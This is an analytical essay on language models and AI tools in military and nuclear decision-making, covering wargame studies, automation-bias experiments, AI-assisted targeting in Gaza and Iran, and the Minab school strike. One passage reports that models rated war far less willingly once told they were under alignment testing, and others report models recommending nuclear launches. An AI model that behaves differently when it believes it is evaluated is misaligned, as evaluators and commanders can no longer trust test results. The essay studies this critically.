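A game at George Mason University suggests that instructions can also push a model towards restraint. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO military representatives in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. Its instructions penalised escalation. The model kept up the pressure with armed coast guard ships, an oil export ban and staged media footage, but it stayed below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than the real Kremlin. Officers who used this model to anticipate Moscow's next move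 might therefore underestimate the danger.

### When a model gives advice

The models in Payne's games played leaders. A model that advises a leader may answer differently, because it is asked to recommend an action rather than take one.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations in 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. About half the scenarios were on escalation, and in those a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The researchers put each question to each model five times and shuffled the options every time.

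The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results can't show whether the models are more aggressive than officers. They cite an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, which found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

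The models' inconsistency is a clearer problem. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear option in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and receive very different advice. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often.

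Asking the same question several times can reveal this inconsistency, but it won't show whether the usual answer is right. League and Dawson compare it to weighing meat with the butcher's thumb on the scale, where a hundred readings will agree closely but all be too high.

The advice also depended on which country was receiving it. On average, the models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This could be a bias from training or reflect real differences in the countries' nuclear policies.

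A model's recommendation can be far more aggressive in a game that rewards aggression. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the opponent couldn't retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and they didn't mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs in every version of the game, including one in which their side would have won without launching.

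The language of the prompt also affected what some models recommended. When a launch was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a follow-up test that specified which language to reason in, the model given an English prompt chose to launch in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The military situation was identical, so an allied staff that translated the question could get different advice.

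Payne, Jensen and colleagues, and Touchent all tested GPT-5.2, so their results show how much one model's behaviour can vary with the task:

| Study and task | GPT-5.2's role | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, games without a deadline | Leader | 1 of 6 games* |
| Payne, games with a deadline | Leader | 8 of 8 games* |
| Jensen and colleagues, escalation questions | Adviser | Under 2% of answers |
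| Touchent, a launch always wins | Adviser | 93–100% of runs |

*Payne's count includes some strategic threats.

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a game contains many decisions and an answer contains only one. But the two adviser tests each asked for a single decision, and their results are near opposite ends of the scale. Calling GPT-5.2 aggressive or cautious without naming the task would therefore be a mistake. An armed force would have to test the model with its own instructions, data and typical questions, and retest it after changing any of them.

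### Newer models and the effect of being tested

AI companies have since released newer models to replace the three in Payne's games. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 20 models, most of them newer than Payne's, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Chupilkin varied the forecasts of success, public support, deaths and economic cost, and asked each model to rate its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100.

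The average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3. Every model's average went down, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's dropped from 27 to almost zero. The added sentence also changed which forecasts most affected the answers, from the chance of success for 17 models without it to civilian deaths for 12 models with it.

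These scores are not probabilities of starting a war, and the short descriptions leave out most of what a real leader would consider. But if an adviser model shows the same drop, a defence ministry that tells the model it is being tested for safety before buying it will see more cautious answers than its commanders will get in a crisis.

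## How officers respond to machine advice and stated probabilities

Critics expect commanders to defer to software, and to be more willing to act when a threat estimate is given as an exact-looking number. Researchers have tested parts of both claims on cadets, serving soldiers and national security officials, but mostly with decisions much less serious than whether to start a war.

### Early experiments

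The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias in 1999. Volunteers did a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers without it did better at monitoring than those with it. Those with the computer missed events that it did not report and followed its wrong recommendations even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

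In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to AI advice in a national security setting, using a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, published in 2024. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while people with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew AI best.

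### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They had five practice rounds with no time limit, then ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer in each round, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI" or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

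The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice:

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Total rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate, rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

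The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they are calculated over all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The AI was wrong in about half the rounds, so the rates for those rounds are about twice as high. The adjusted estimates also account for differences in age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. The cadets' estimate is based on very few mistakes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%.

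A more serious problem is that the count of rejected advice almost certainly includes many rounds in which a cadet was already right. The cadets received correct AI advice in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of these as rejections. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice. Yet in practice they had chosen correctly between the same two options 77% of the time. Kahn and colleagues warn that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the AI. But these counts can't support their conclusion that participants were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

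The comparison between cadets and the public is sounder, though the two groups differed in more than military training. Members of the public got only 52% of the practice rounds right, little better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice, so some of the public's greater readiness to follow it may have been sensible. The cadets also took the test three years after the public and had seen much more of AI. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. In their adjusted analysis, neither practice scores nor experience of AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. Training may explain why the cadets resisted the advice more, but the experiment can't confirm it.

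Cadets changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI, so they may simply have been willing to take advice. The description of the adviser mattered more than whether it was human. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. These advisers were wrong just as often as the others, though Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-judged trust. A supplier's assurance could likewise make users more willing to follow an attack-warning system, whose accuracy nobody can properly check.

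The design may also have made wrong advice easier to resist. Participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas an officer at a headquarters may see the software's assessment first. The advice was also wrong half the time, unlike a good system's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate. The experiment didn't test errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the AI had missed.

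### Labels that made no difference

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report finding no effect of machine advice in experiments with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. The trainees played gunners who controlled a remote weapon and had to protect soldiers on a reconnaissance mission.

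Each trainee watched 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, in which a stranger appeared near the soldiers. The rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. They should therefore have fired at someone aiming a rifle and held fire if the person had only a camera or phone. Some clips included boxes and labels like those of real object-recognition software. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others.

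Neither correct nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on the trainees' decisions, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. Even in the most precise comparison, the margin of error for correct labels ran from lowering the odds of a right decision by about a third to raising them by about half, relative to the average clip.

For the sharper version of one scene, the published estimates imply that the trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera, which means they usually shot a harmless person. Better information, which optimists about decision support hope will prevent this kind of mistake, could help the trainees only if they paid attention to it.

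Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which probably encouraged them to ignore the labels. The researchers also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. A head of government can't see on a screen whether an enemy intends to attack and has to rely on somebody's interpretation, so she may find software harder to ignore than the trainees did.

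### Israeli personnel and recommended strikes

The largest experiments on serving personnel also found them reluctant to rely on machines. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a detailed replica of a real targeting system. Participants received intelligence from either the software or human officers, then decided whether to approve strikes.

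*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from humans than when it came from AI. The difference was clearest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind a recommendation. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

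This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically favour a machine's recommendation. But approval rates don't show whether participants approved the right strikes. They could have been less willing to follow the software than to follow a human officer, and still have followed both too often. If extra detail in an explanation makes officers more willing to act on the software's recommendation, it helps when the recommendation is right and does harm when it is wrong.

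The results also seem to conflict with reports from the war in Gaza, cited in the paper itself, that operators approved some of Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. A reader who raises these reports in a comment on Schneier's blog post about the study, *AI for Military Support* (2026), wonders whether participants behaved differently because they knew that researchers were watching. Kahn and colleagues instead think the early accounts of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, the approvals would reflect official policy more than automation bias.

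### What senior officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose students are the pool from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. In October 2023, each officer rated nine imaginary uses of AI in a large war against a powerful enemy. The survey randomly combined features such as accuracy, human control and civilian casualties, so Lushenko could estimate how much each feature changed the officers' trust, on a scale from 0 to 1.

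Civilian casualties affected officers' trust most, with the highest level reducing it by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The greatest accuracy raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate accuracy, though one officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with shared human and machine control, and international regulation raised it by about the same amount. Whether China or Russia also used the technology made no clear difference, so the survey offers little support for the idea that officers trust AI more because a rival has it.

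The survey is less informative about advice on going to war. It described a new military technology and its results, including how many civilians died, before asking officers how much they trusted it, but a leader warned of an attack has to decide without knowing the result. The effect of casualties on trust may also reflect disapproval of the operation rather than doubt about the software's accuracy. Lushenko expects the same attitudes to apply at every level of war, but suggests that researchers who disagree adapt the survey to decisions such as deterrence or how to end a war.

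People's stated views of AI may also be a poor guide to whether they follow its advice. The West Point cadets were more sceptical than the public that AI is more accurate than humans. Yet in the adjusted analysis, participants' attitudes to AI didn't predict who would accept its wrong advice.

### When numbers replace words

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested whether stating probabilities as percentages instead of words makes people more willing to act. They surveyed 407 national security officials, most of them American officers around the rank of colonel, and 3,017 members of the public online.

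In one experiment, 208 of the officials read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some read the analysts' estimates in words such as "likely", and others as percentages. They then rated from one to seven how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information.

Numeric probabilities didn't make the officials more willing to act. Across all three scenarios, their average support was 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the public it was 0.45 points lower, which was statistically significant. The clear evidence that numbers made officials more cautious comes from one scenario, the hostage rescue. A separate group of 199 officials read only the version of it that was neither the most nor the least promising. With numbers, their support for the rescue fell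 from 5.33 to 4.52, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The first group's support for the same version fell by a similar 0.92 points.

Part of the caution may have come from the way the researchers turned words into numbers. They assigned each word a percentage from the middle of its official range. But people often understand these words differently, as an older review by Mosteller and Youtz found:

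| Statement about the hostage rescue | Word | Percentage shown | Usual meaning of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hostages are at the site | Likely | 65% | 69% |
| If so, troops can rescue them alive | Very likely | 80% | 85% |
| The raid harms civilians | Unlikely | 35% | 16% |

With the percentages shown, the chance of a successful rescue is 0.65 × 0.80, or 52%. With the usual meanings of the words, it is about 59%, and the risk to civilians is less than half as high. Officials who read numbers may therefore have judged a worse plan, rather than judging the same plan more carefully. However, Friedman and colleagues showed the words in order on a scale, which should have reduced the difference.

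The same change could make a leader more willing to strike first. A number that reveals more doubt about a rescue's success is a reason to hold back, but replacing "unlikely" with "35%" in an attack warning makes the danger look greater. A ship's captain who would strike at a 30% chance of attack might wait after reading "unlikely" and fire after reading "35%". The experiment included no such case. Its estimates also came from human analysts, who stressed that their judgements were subjective and their information incomplete, while software may give a number without those caveats.

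Numbers had a different effect when officials made the estimates themselves. The 208 officials answered questions about world affairs, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Estimates given in percentages averaged 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 points for those given in words. The percentage estimates also had about 14% larger errors on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a stated probability and what happened. The officials who were worst at the task accounted for most of the difference.

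An intelligence staff that asks its analysts to enter their judgements as percentages could introduce overconfidence before the software calculates anything. This overconfidence may be fairly easy to reduce. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, two minutes of training significantly improved officials' performance.

### What went wrong aboard the USS Vincennes

The *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the crew showed algorithm aversion by rejecting a correct identification from Aegis. The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports only part of that account.

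Much of the information available on the ship was correct. The Pentagon first said that the aircraft had been diving towards the ship from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, but the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Fogarty found it was at 10,000 feet and climbing. He also found that it was sending a civilian identification signal, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014).

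But the Aegis data did not establish that the plane was an airliner, because a military aircraft can also send a civilian signal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane would still have counted as unidentified and assumed hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The crew had correct data about the plane's height and signal, but Aegis had not clearly classified it as harmless.

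A change of track number may have caused part of the confusion. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then replaced it with 4131, the number used by a nearby American ship, the USS *Sides*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how the captain of the *Vincennes*, Will Rogers, asked about 4474 and was told it was descending at 450 knots. By then, 4474 belonged to an American jet, which was descending at that speed. A Naval Postgraduate School paper, *The Vicennes incident*, treats the mix-up as one possible explanation for the false report that the airliner was descending. The mix-up can't fully explain the decision to fire, because Rogers already had permission to fire when that report came.

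If the crew misread the data or asked about the wrong aircraft, they didn't knowingly reject a machine's advice. After the investigation, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced both changes to the displays on these cruisers and psychological testing for their operators, so he evidently didn't think the crew's judgement was the only problem.

The captain of the *Sides* made a mistake closer to automation bias. His radar showed the aircraft climbing steadily, and he detected none of the signals he would have expected from an F-14 fighter. He concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* gave its crew better information than he had, so he didn't tell them.

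### No experiment has tested a warning of attack

Researchers have yet to test how senior commanders respond when software warns of an enemy attack and they must decide whether to strike first. Lushenko's officers were senior but only rated their trust. The cadets identified aircraft or shot at figures on a screen, the Israeli personnel approved strikes in a war already under way, and the American officials judged limited operations.

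The participants also had little at stake. West Point offered cadets bonus points worth 0.1% of their course mark for completing the survey, whatever answers they gave. Real danger could make officers more or less willing to follow a machine's advice. The Israeli personnel became more reluctant to follow software when more civilians were at risk, but a commander who fears losing his ship may accept any warning that supports firing.

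A closer test would randomly divide senior officers into three groups and give them all the same ambiguous reports of troop movements. One group would receive no estimate, another an analyst's estimate of an 80% chance of attack, and the third the same estimate from software. All the officers could strike, take precautions or wait for more information. The movements would be preparation for an attack in some cases and an exercise in others, so the organisers could count both mistaken strikes and attacks that the officers failed to prevent.

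Such a test would need many officers. If 30% of those without an estimate chose to strike, the test would need about 90 officers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. Detecting a rise to 40% would take about 350 in each group, or more than a thousand in all. Few countries have that many officers senior enough to advise on a first strike, so even a careful experiment could miss an effect that would matter in a real crisis.

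## Whether faster analysis leaves less time to think

Cadets in the West Point experiment had at most ten seconds to look at each aircraft. A head of government warned of an attack may have anywhere from minutes to days, and it isn't obvious whether faster software would give her more or less time to think.

"Speed" can refer to three lengths of time. Production time is how long a staff and its software take to turn raw data into an assessment. The decision window is the time between the first sign of danger and the point when somebody must decide. Questioning time is how long people spend challenging the assessment before they act on it. Cutting production time leaves more of the window for questioning, but only if the window stays the same length and nobody uses the saved time for other work.

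### Where the saved time goes

Suppose ten officers in a targeting cell each work ten hours a day, or 6,000 minutes in total. Each target takes 60 minutes of an officer's time to prepare and 40 to question, so they handle 60 targets a day. New software then cuts preparation to 10 minutes. Suppose also that one proposed target in ten is wrong, and that officers catch a quarter of the errors if they question each target for 10 minutes, three quarters if they take 40, and nine tenths if they take 90.

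| What the commander chooses | Targets a day | Questioning time for each | Wrong targets approved a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 60 | 40 minutes | 1.5 |
| Keep the same number of targets | 60 | 90 minutes | 0.6 |
| Keep the same questioning time | 120 | 40 minutes | 3 |
| Demand 300 targets | 300 | 10 minutes | 22.5 |

The same program can therefore more than halve the number of mistakes or multiply it by 15, depending only on what the commander asks for.

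A leader deciding whether to strike first has one decision to make, so she can use the time saved by faster analysis only to think for longer or to act sooner. But if the software used by the analysts who send her warnings raises ten false alarms a day, they may rush each check, and she could then take her time considering a warning that nobody had examined properly.

### Deadlines set by physics

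*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes an inherent shortage of time from one that an organisation creates. Its example of an inherent shortage is missile warning. A nuclear missile usually lands less than 30 minutes after launch, whatever software the defender has. Soviet officers faced this limit during a false alarm in 1983.

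Supporters of AI in early warning hope it will recognise a launch sooner and leave leaders more of those minutes. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this. Even if a system is accurate on average, leaders can't tell from that whether a particular alarm is a rare mistake. Machine-learning systems also make errors that a person looking at the same picture would avoid, and their reasoning is hard to inspect. Someone therefore has to check the alarm, which could use up the time saved.

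Suppose missiles will land in 25 minutes. Officers need 6 minutes to assess the radar data, and sending and carrying out an order takes 9, which leaves the president 10 minutes to decide. Software that makes the assessment in 1 minute would give her 15. If officers then take 4 minutes to confirm the result, she has 11, but if they take 7, she has 8, which is less than she had without the software.

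The objection is weaker than it looks, because checking counts against the software only if the older method didn't need it. Human readings of radar data can also be wrong, and a careful president would want someone to confirm them. Officers can check a second sensor while the president is already talking to her advisers. Finding out whether the missiles exist is also a good use of the time.

### Deadlines an army sets for itself

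Amoroso and colleagues use Israel's targeting in Gaza with Gospel and Lavender as an example of time pressure that comes from an organisation rather than from an incoming missile. Their example draws on a report in the magazine +972, which relied on anonymous sources. With software proposing targets, the army's targeting division went from producing 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source said that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced, compared the work to a factory, and said there was "no time to delve deep into the target". Another said that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions, just to make sure the target was male. Lavender reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases.

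At 100 targets a day, a single reviewer on duty round the clock would have more than 14 minutes for each. The 20-second figure comes from a separate article about Lavender, which may have produced many more names, so the two figures can't simply be combined. If both figures did describe the same work, the number of targets wouldn't explain such short checks.

The 20-second figure is disputed. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, calls the reporting on Lavender politically contested. Kahn and colleagues doubt the figure and put more weight on the level of confidence commanders had accepted.

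Both accounts could be partly right, since an army that has accepted a 10% error rate has little reason to check each name at length. Suppose Lavender flags 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and a 20-second check catches none of the errors. Checking everyone would take less than six hours of staff time. A ten-minute check that caught half the errors would take 167 hours, or about three extra hours of work for each wrongly flagged person it spared. An army that decided against the longer check would be making a policy choice, and the same people would die whether or not any reviewer trusted the machine too much.

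Longer reviews would help to separate the two explanations. If haste caused the mistakes, reviewers with ten minutes should reject more of the wrong names. If commanders had set a low standard for approval, reviewers would still approve many of those names.

### A thousand targets in the first day

The United States and Israel worked at a higher tempo when they attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven, and 13,000 within a month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them.

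One person reviewing a thousand targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel would have about 29 minutes per target, or about 14 if they worked 12-hour shifts with ten on duty at a time. Requiring two people to review every target separately would halve that again, to about seven minutes.

These figures assume that all the reviewing happened on the day, which is probably wrong for fixed sites. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list compiled over decades, and that people normally review each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Twenty reviewers on duty for a full 48 hours would have had 58 minutes for each target. The shortest times are more likely for moving targets, which staff find during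 the fighting.

The public staffing figures don't show how long reviewers had. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) to a House subcommittee in May that Maven had over 50,000 users, but he didn't say how many people reviewed targets. Albergotti mentions thousands of people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photos to build target lists, which is a different job from approving a strike. The figure of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 describes the Army's earlier use of Maven, not the reviewers in the Iran war. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* suggests that members of Congress may know little more than the public.

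Stanley said Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures measure how fast the military could produce and coordinate targets, not how long officers spent questioning a target once they received it.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window for review, but he gave no measured time. He also thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. In July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in late November. Commanders seem to have used faster production mainly to strike more, which fits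 the last row of the table better than the second.

### The school at Minab

The sites hit on the first day included the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed at the school, most of them children, though other tolls differ.

The school stood on land once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls, separate entrances and a playground had appeared years before the strike, and some American analysts had noticed them. But nobody had entered the change in the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that officers then produced coordinates from the old record without checking it against current images.

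The error was therefore years old when the war began, but haste seems to have removed a chance to correct it. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. Staff also had far more to check than usual, because the military had reportedly added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the preceding weeks (Newswav, *Old intelligence and AI?*). If CNN's sources are right, people overrode a sound warning from their software, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias.

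Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed the people who built the target list, and he noted that an internet search could have revealed the school. In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon inquiry had found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI, as well as the outdated record and a misclassification of the site. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

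These accounts are compatible. Analysts could have left a bad record in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of it, and an officer could have approved the strike. The outdated record is the best-supported of these claims. The evidence that Maven recommended the site comes from officials' accounts of an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published as of 26 November, and it remains unclear what the reviewers saw or how long they looked.

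More time would not necessarily have saved the school. A reviewer who studied the same record for another hour would still have read that the building was military. To learn otherwise, the reviewer would have needed a recent satellite image, a web search or a call to the analysts who had noticed the playground. Extra time is useful when people use it to find information that the assessment left out. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He also said that AI which only copies existing tasks can speed up this kind of error.

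Palantir has responded by changing Maven to recheck intelligence before recommending a target. Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More automation may be sensible, since a program can compare old and new images of thousands of sites in the time a person takes to examine a few. But a program that only rereads the database will repeat the database's mistakes. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) also found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which is another reason for caution.

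### Options that never reach the screen

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were probably speaking at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission's five witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutes, and none represented the Pentagon or Palantir, so they were poorly placed to say how long reviews had taken in Iran.

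Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, gives one reason why approval can mean little. In what he calls the triage trap, software decides which options a commander sees. Suppose a drone has found three buildings that might hold an enemy headquarters. If the screen shows all three and the commander picks the wrong one because the software ranked it first, that is automation bias. In the triage trap, the screen shows only one building, and the commander can only approve or reject it.

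He describes a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was monitoring a hotel's security cameras for a member of the other team. The man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system gave that camera a low priority and ranked stronger matches from elsewhere above it. An analyst found the man only after another sensor suggested that he had left. The analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk.

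Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias too sharply. Most researchers count errors of omission as automation bias, and the hotel case looks much like one. It is more useful to ask whether the person could have looked elsewhere. If the analyst ignored the other camera feeds on the next monitor, he relied on the software too much, but if the software controlled everything he could see, even a very sceptical analyst would have missed the man.

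The West Point cadets always knew both possible answers, so the test could measure whether they trusted bad advice but not whether they would notice a missing option. A leader facing a warning of attack might see "strike now" and "raise readiness" on her screen, but not "wait an hour for the satellite". An extra hour to decide wouldn't help her unless someone in the room thought of waiting for the satellite.

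Human staffs filter options too, and Talbert accepts that the problem is older than AI. A planning team may consider a dozen plans and bring the general three, but the general can ask what it rejected and why. At Minab, too, the filtering seems to have resulted partly from an ordinary failure of record-keeping. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators blamed a missed note from an analyst and systems that didn't communicate.

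### What hurry does to reliance on advice

Amoroso and colleagues expect time pressure to make automation bias worse. They draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slower, deliberate reasoning. When time is short, people tend to accept the first answer that comes to mind, and they build a story from the information in front of them without considering what is missing. A reviewer can easily see a list of targets on a screen but has to make an effort to find reasons to reject one. He also risks personal blame if he overrides the software and is wrong, whereas he can blame the software if he follows it.

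That mechanism is plausible, but finding over-reliance in a hurried job doesn't show that the hurry caused it. The West Point test can't settle this, because its main rounds were all hurried. It also provides little evidence about how an officer with ten minutes to decide would act, and even less about a cabinet with two days.

Relying more on software under pressure can also be sensible. If an officer with ten seconds to decide identifies 60% of aircraft correctly and the software identifies 80%, he should usually follow the software. With ten minutes and a second radar, he might reach 90%, and following the software blindly would then make him less accurate. In this example the short deadline causes the harm, and telling him to trust the software less would lead to more mistakes. To test this, an experiment would need to give officers the same mixture of right and wrong advice, vary the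 time from seconds to at least several minutes, and let them consult other sources.

### From choosing targets to starting a war

The wars in Gaza and Iran provide only indirect evidence about first strikes. Most of it concerns how militaries chose which people or buildings to hit after leaders had decided to go to war. The attack on Iran opened a new round of fighting, but the reports about Maven describe how the military selected and struck targets. They don't show that a computer's estimate persuaded anyone to attack.

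Choosing a target and starting a war are also different kinds of decision. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike can still anger a government whose help is needed for a peace settlement. No fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question, which dominates any decision to start a war. Leaders may therefore insist on more time for that decision than a targeting cell gets, however quickly the data arrive.

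Faster targeting could still make a first strike more likely even if leaders spend just as long thinking. Suppose a leader has the 60% strike threshold from the earlier example. If her forces can now destroy far more of the enemy's weapons on the first day, the harm from striking first might fall from 60 to 50, which would lower her threshold to 50%. At an estimate of 55%, she would have waited before but would now attack. The enemy's leaders can make the same calculation and may conclude that they have to decide before her forces move.

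In September it emerged that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because the AI-assisted intelligence report mentioned earlier wrongly said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Keating, citing CNN, writes that military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake, and that one source thought the incident "almost started a war" between the United States and China. It isn't clear how the mistake was discovered, but getting the aircraft and a boarding party into position took time, and a quicker operation would have left less time to find the error.

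## What leaders did when warned of attack

No government is publicly known to have started a war because of a computed warning. The closest cases are a Soviet computer model meant to warn of an American attack, several false missile alarms during the Cold War, and the false report about a Chinese ship in 2026. In each case, somebody doubted the warning or decided to wait.

### A Soviet index of American superiority

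In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, built a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. Its name, VRYAN, came from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The main public source on the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials and read hundreds of documents, but it didn't know exactly what data the model used. Censors removed parts of the review before its release.

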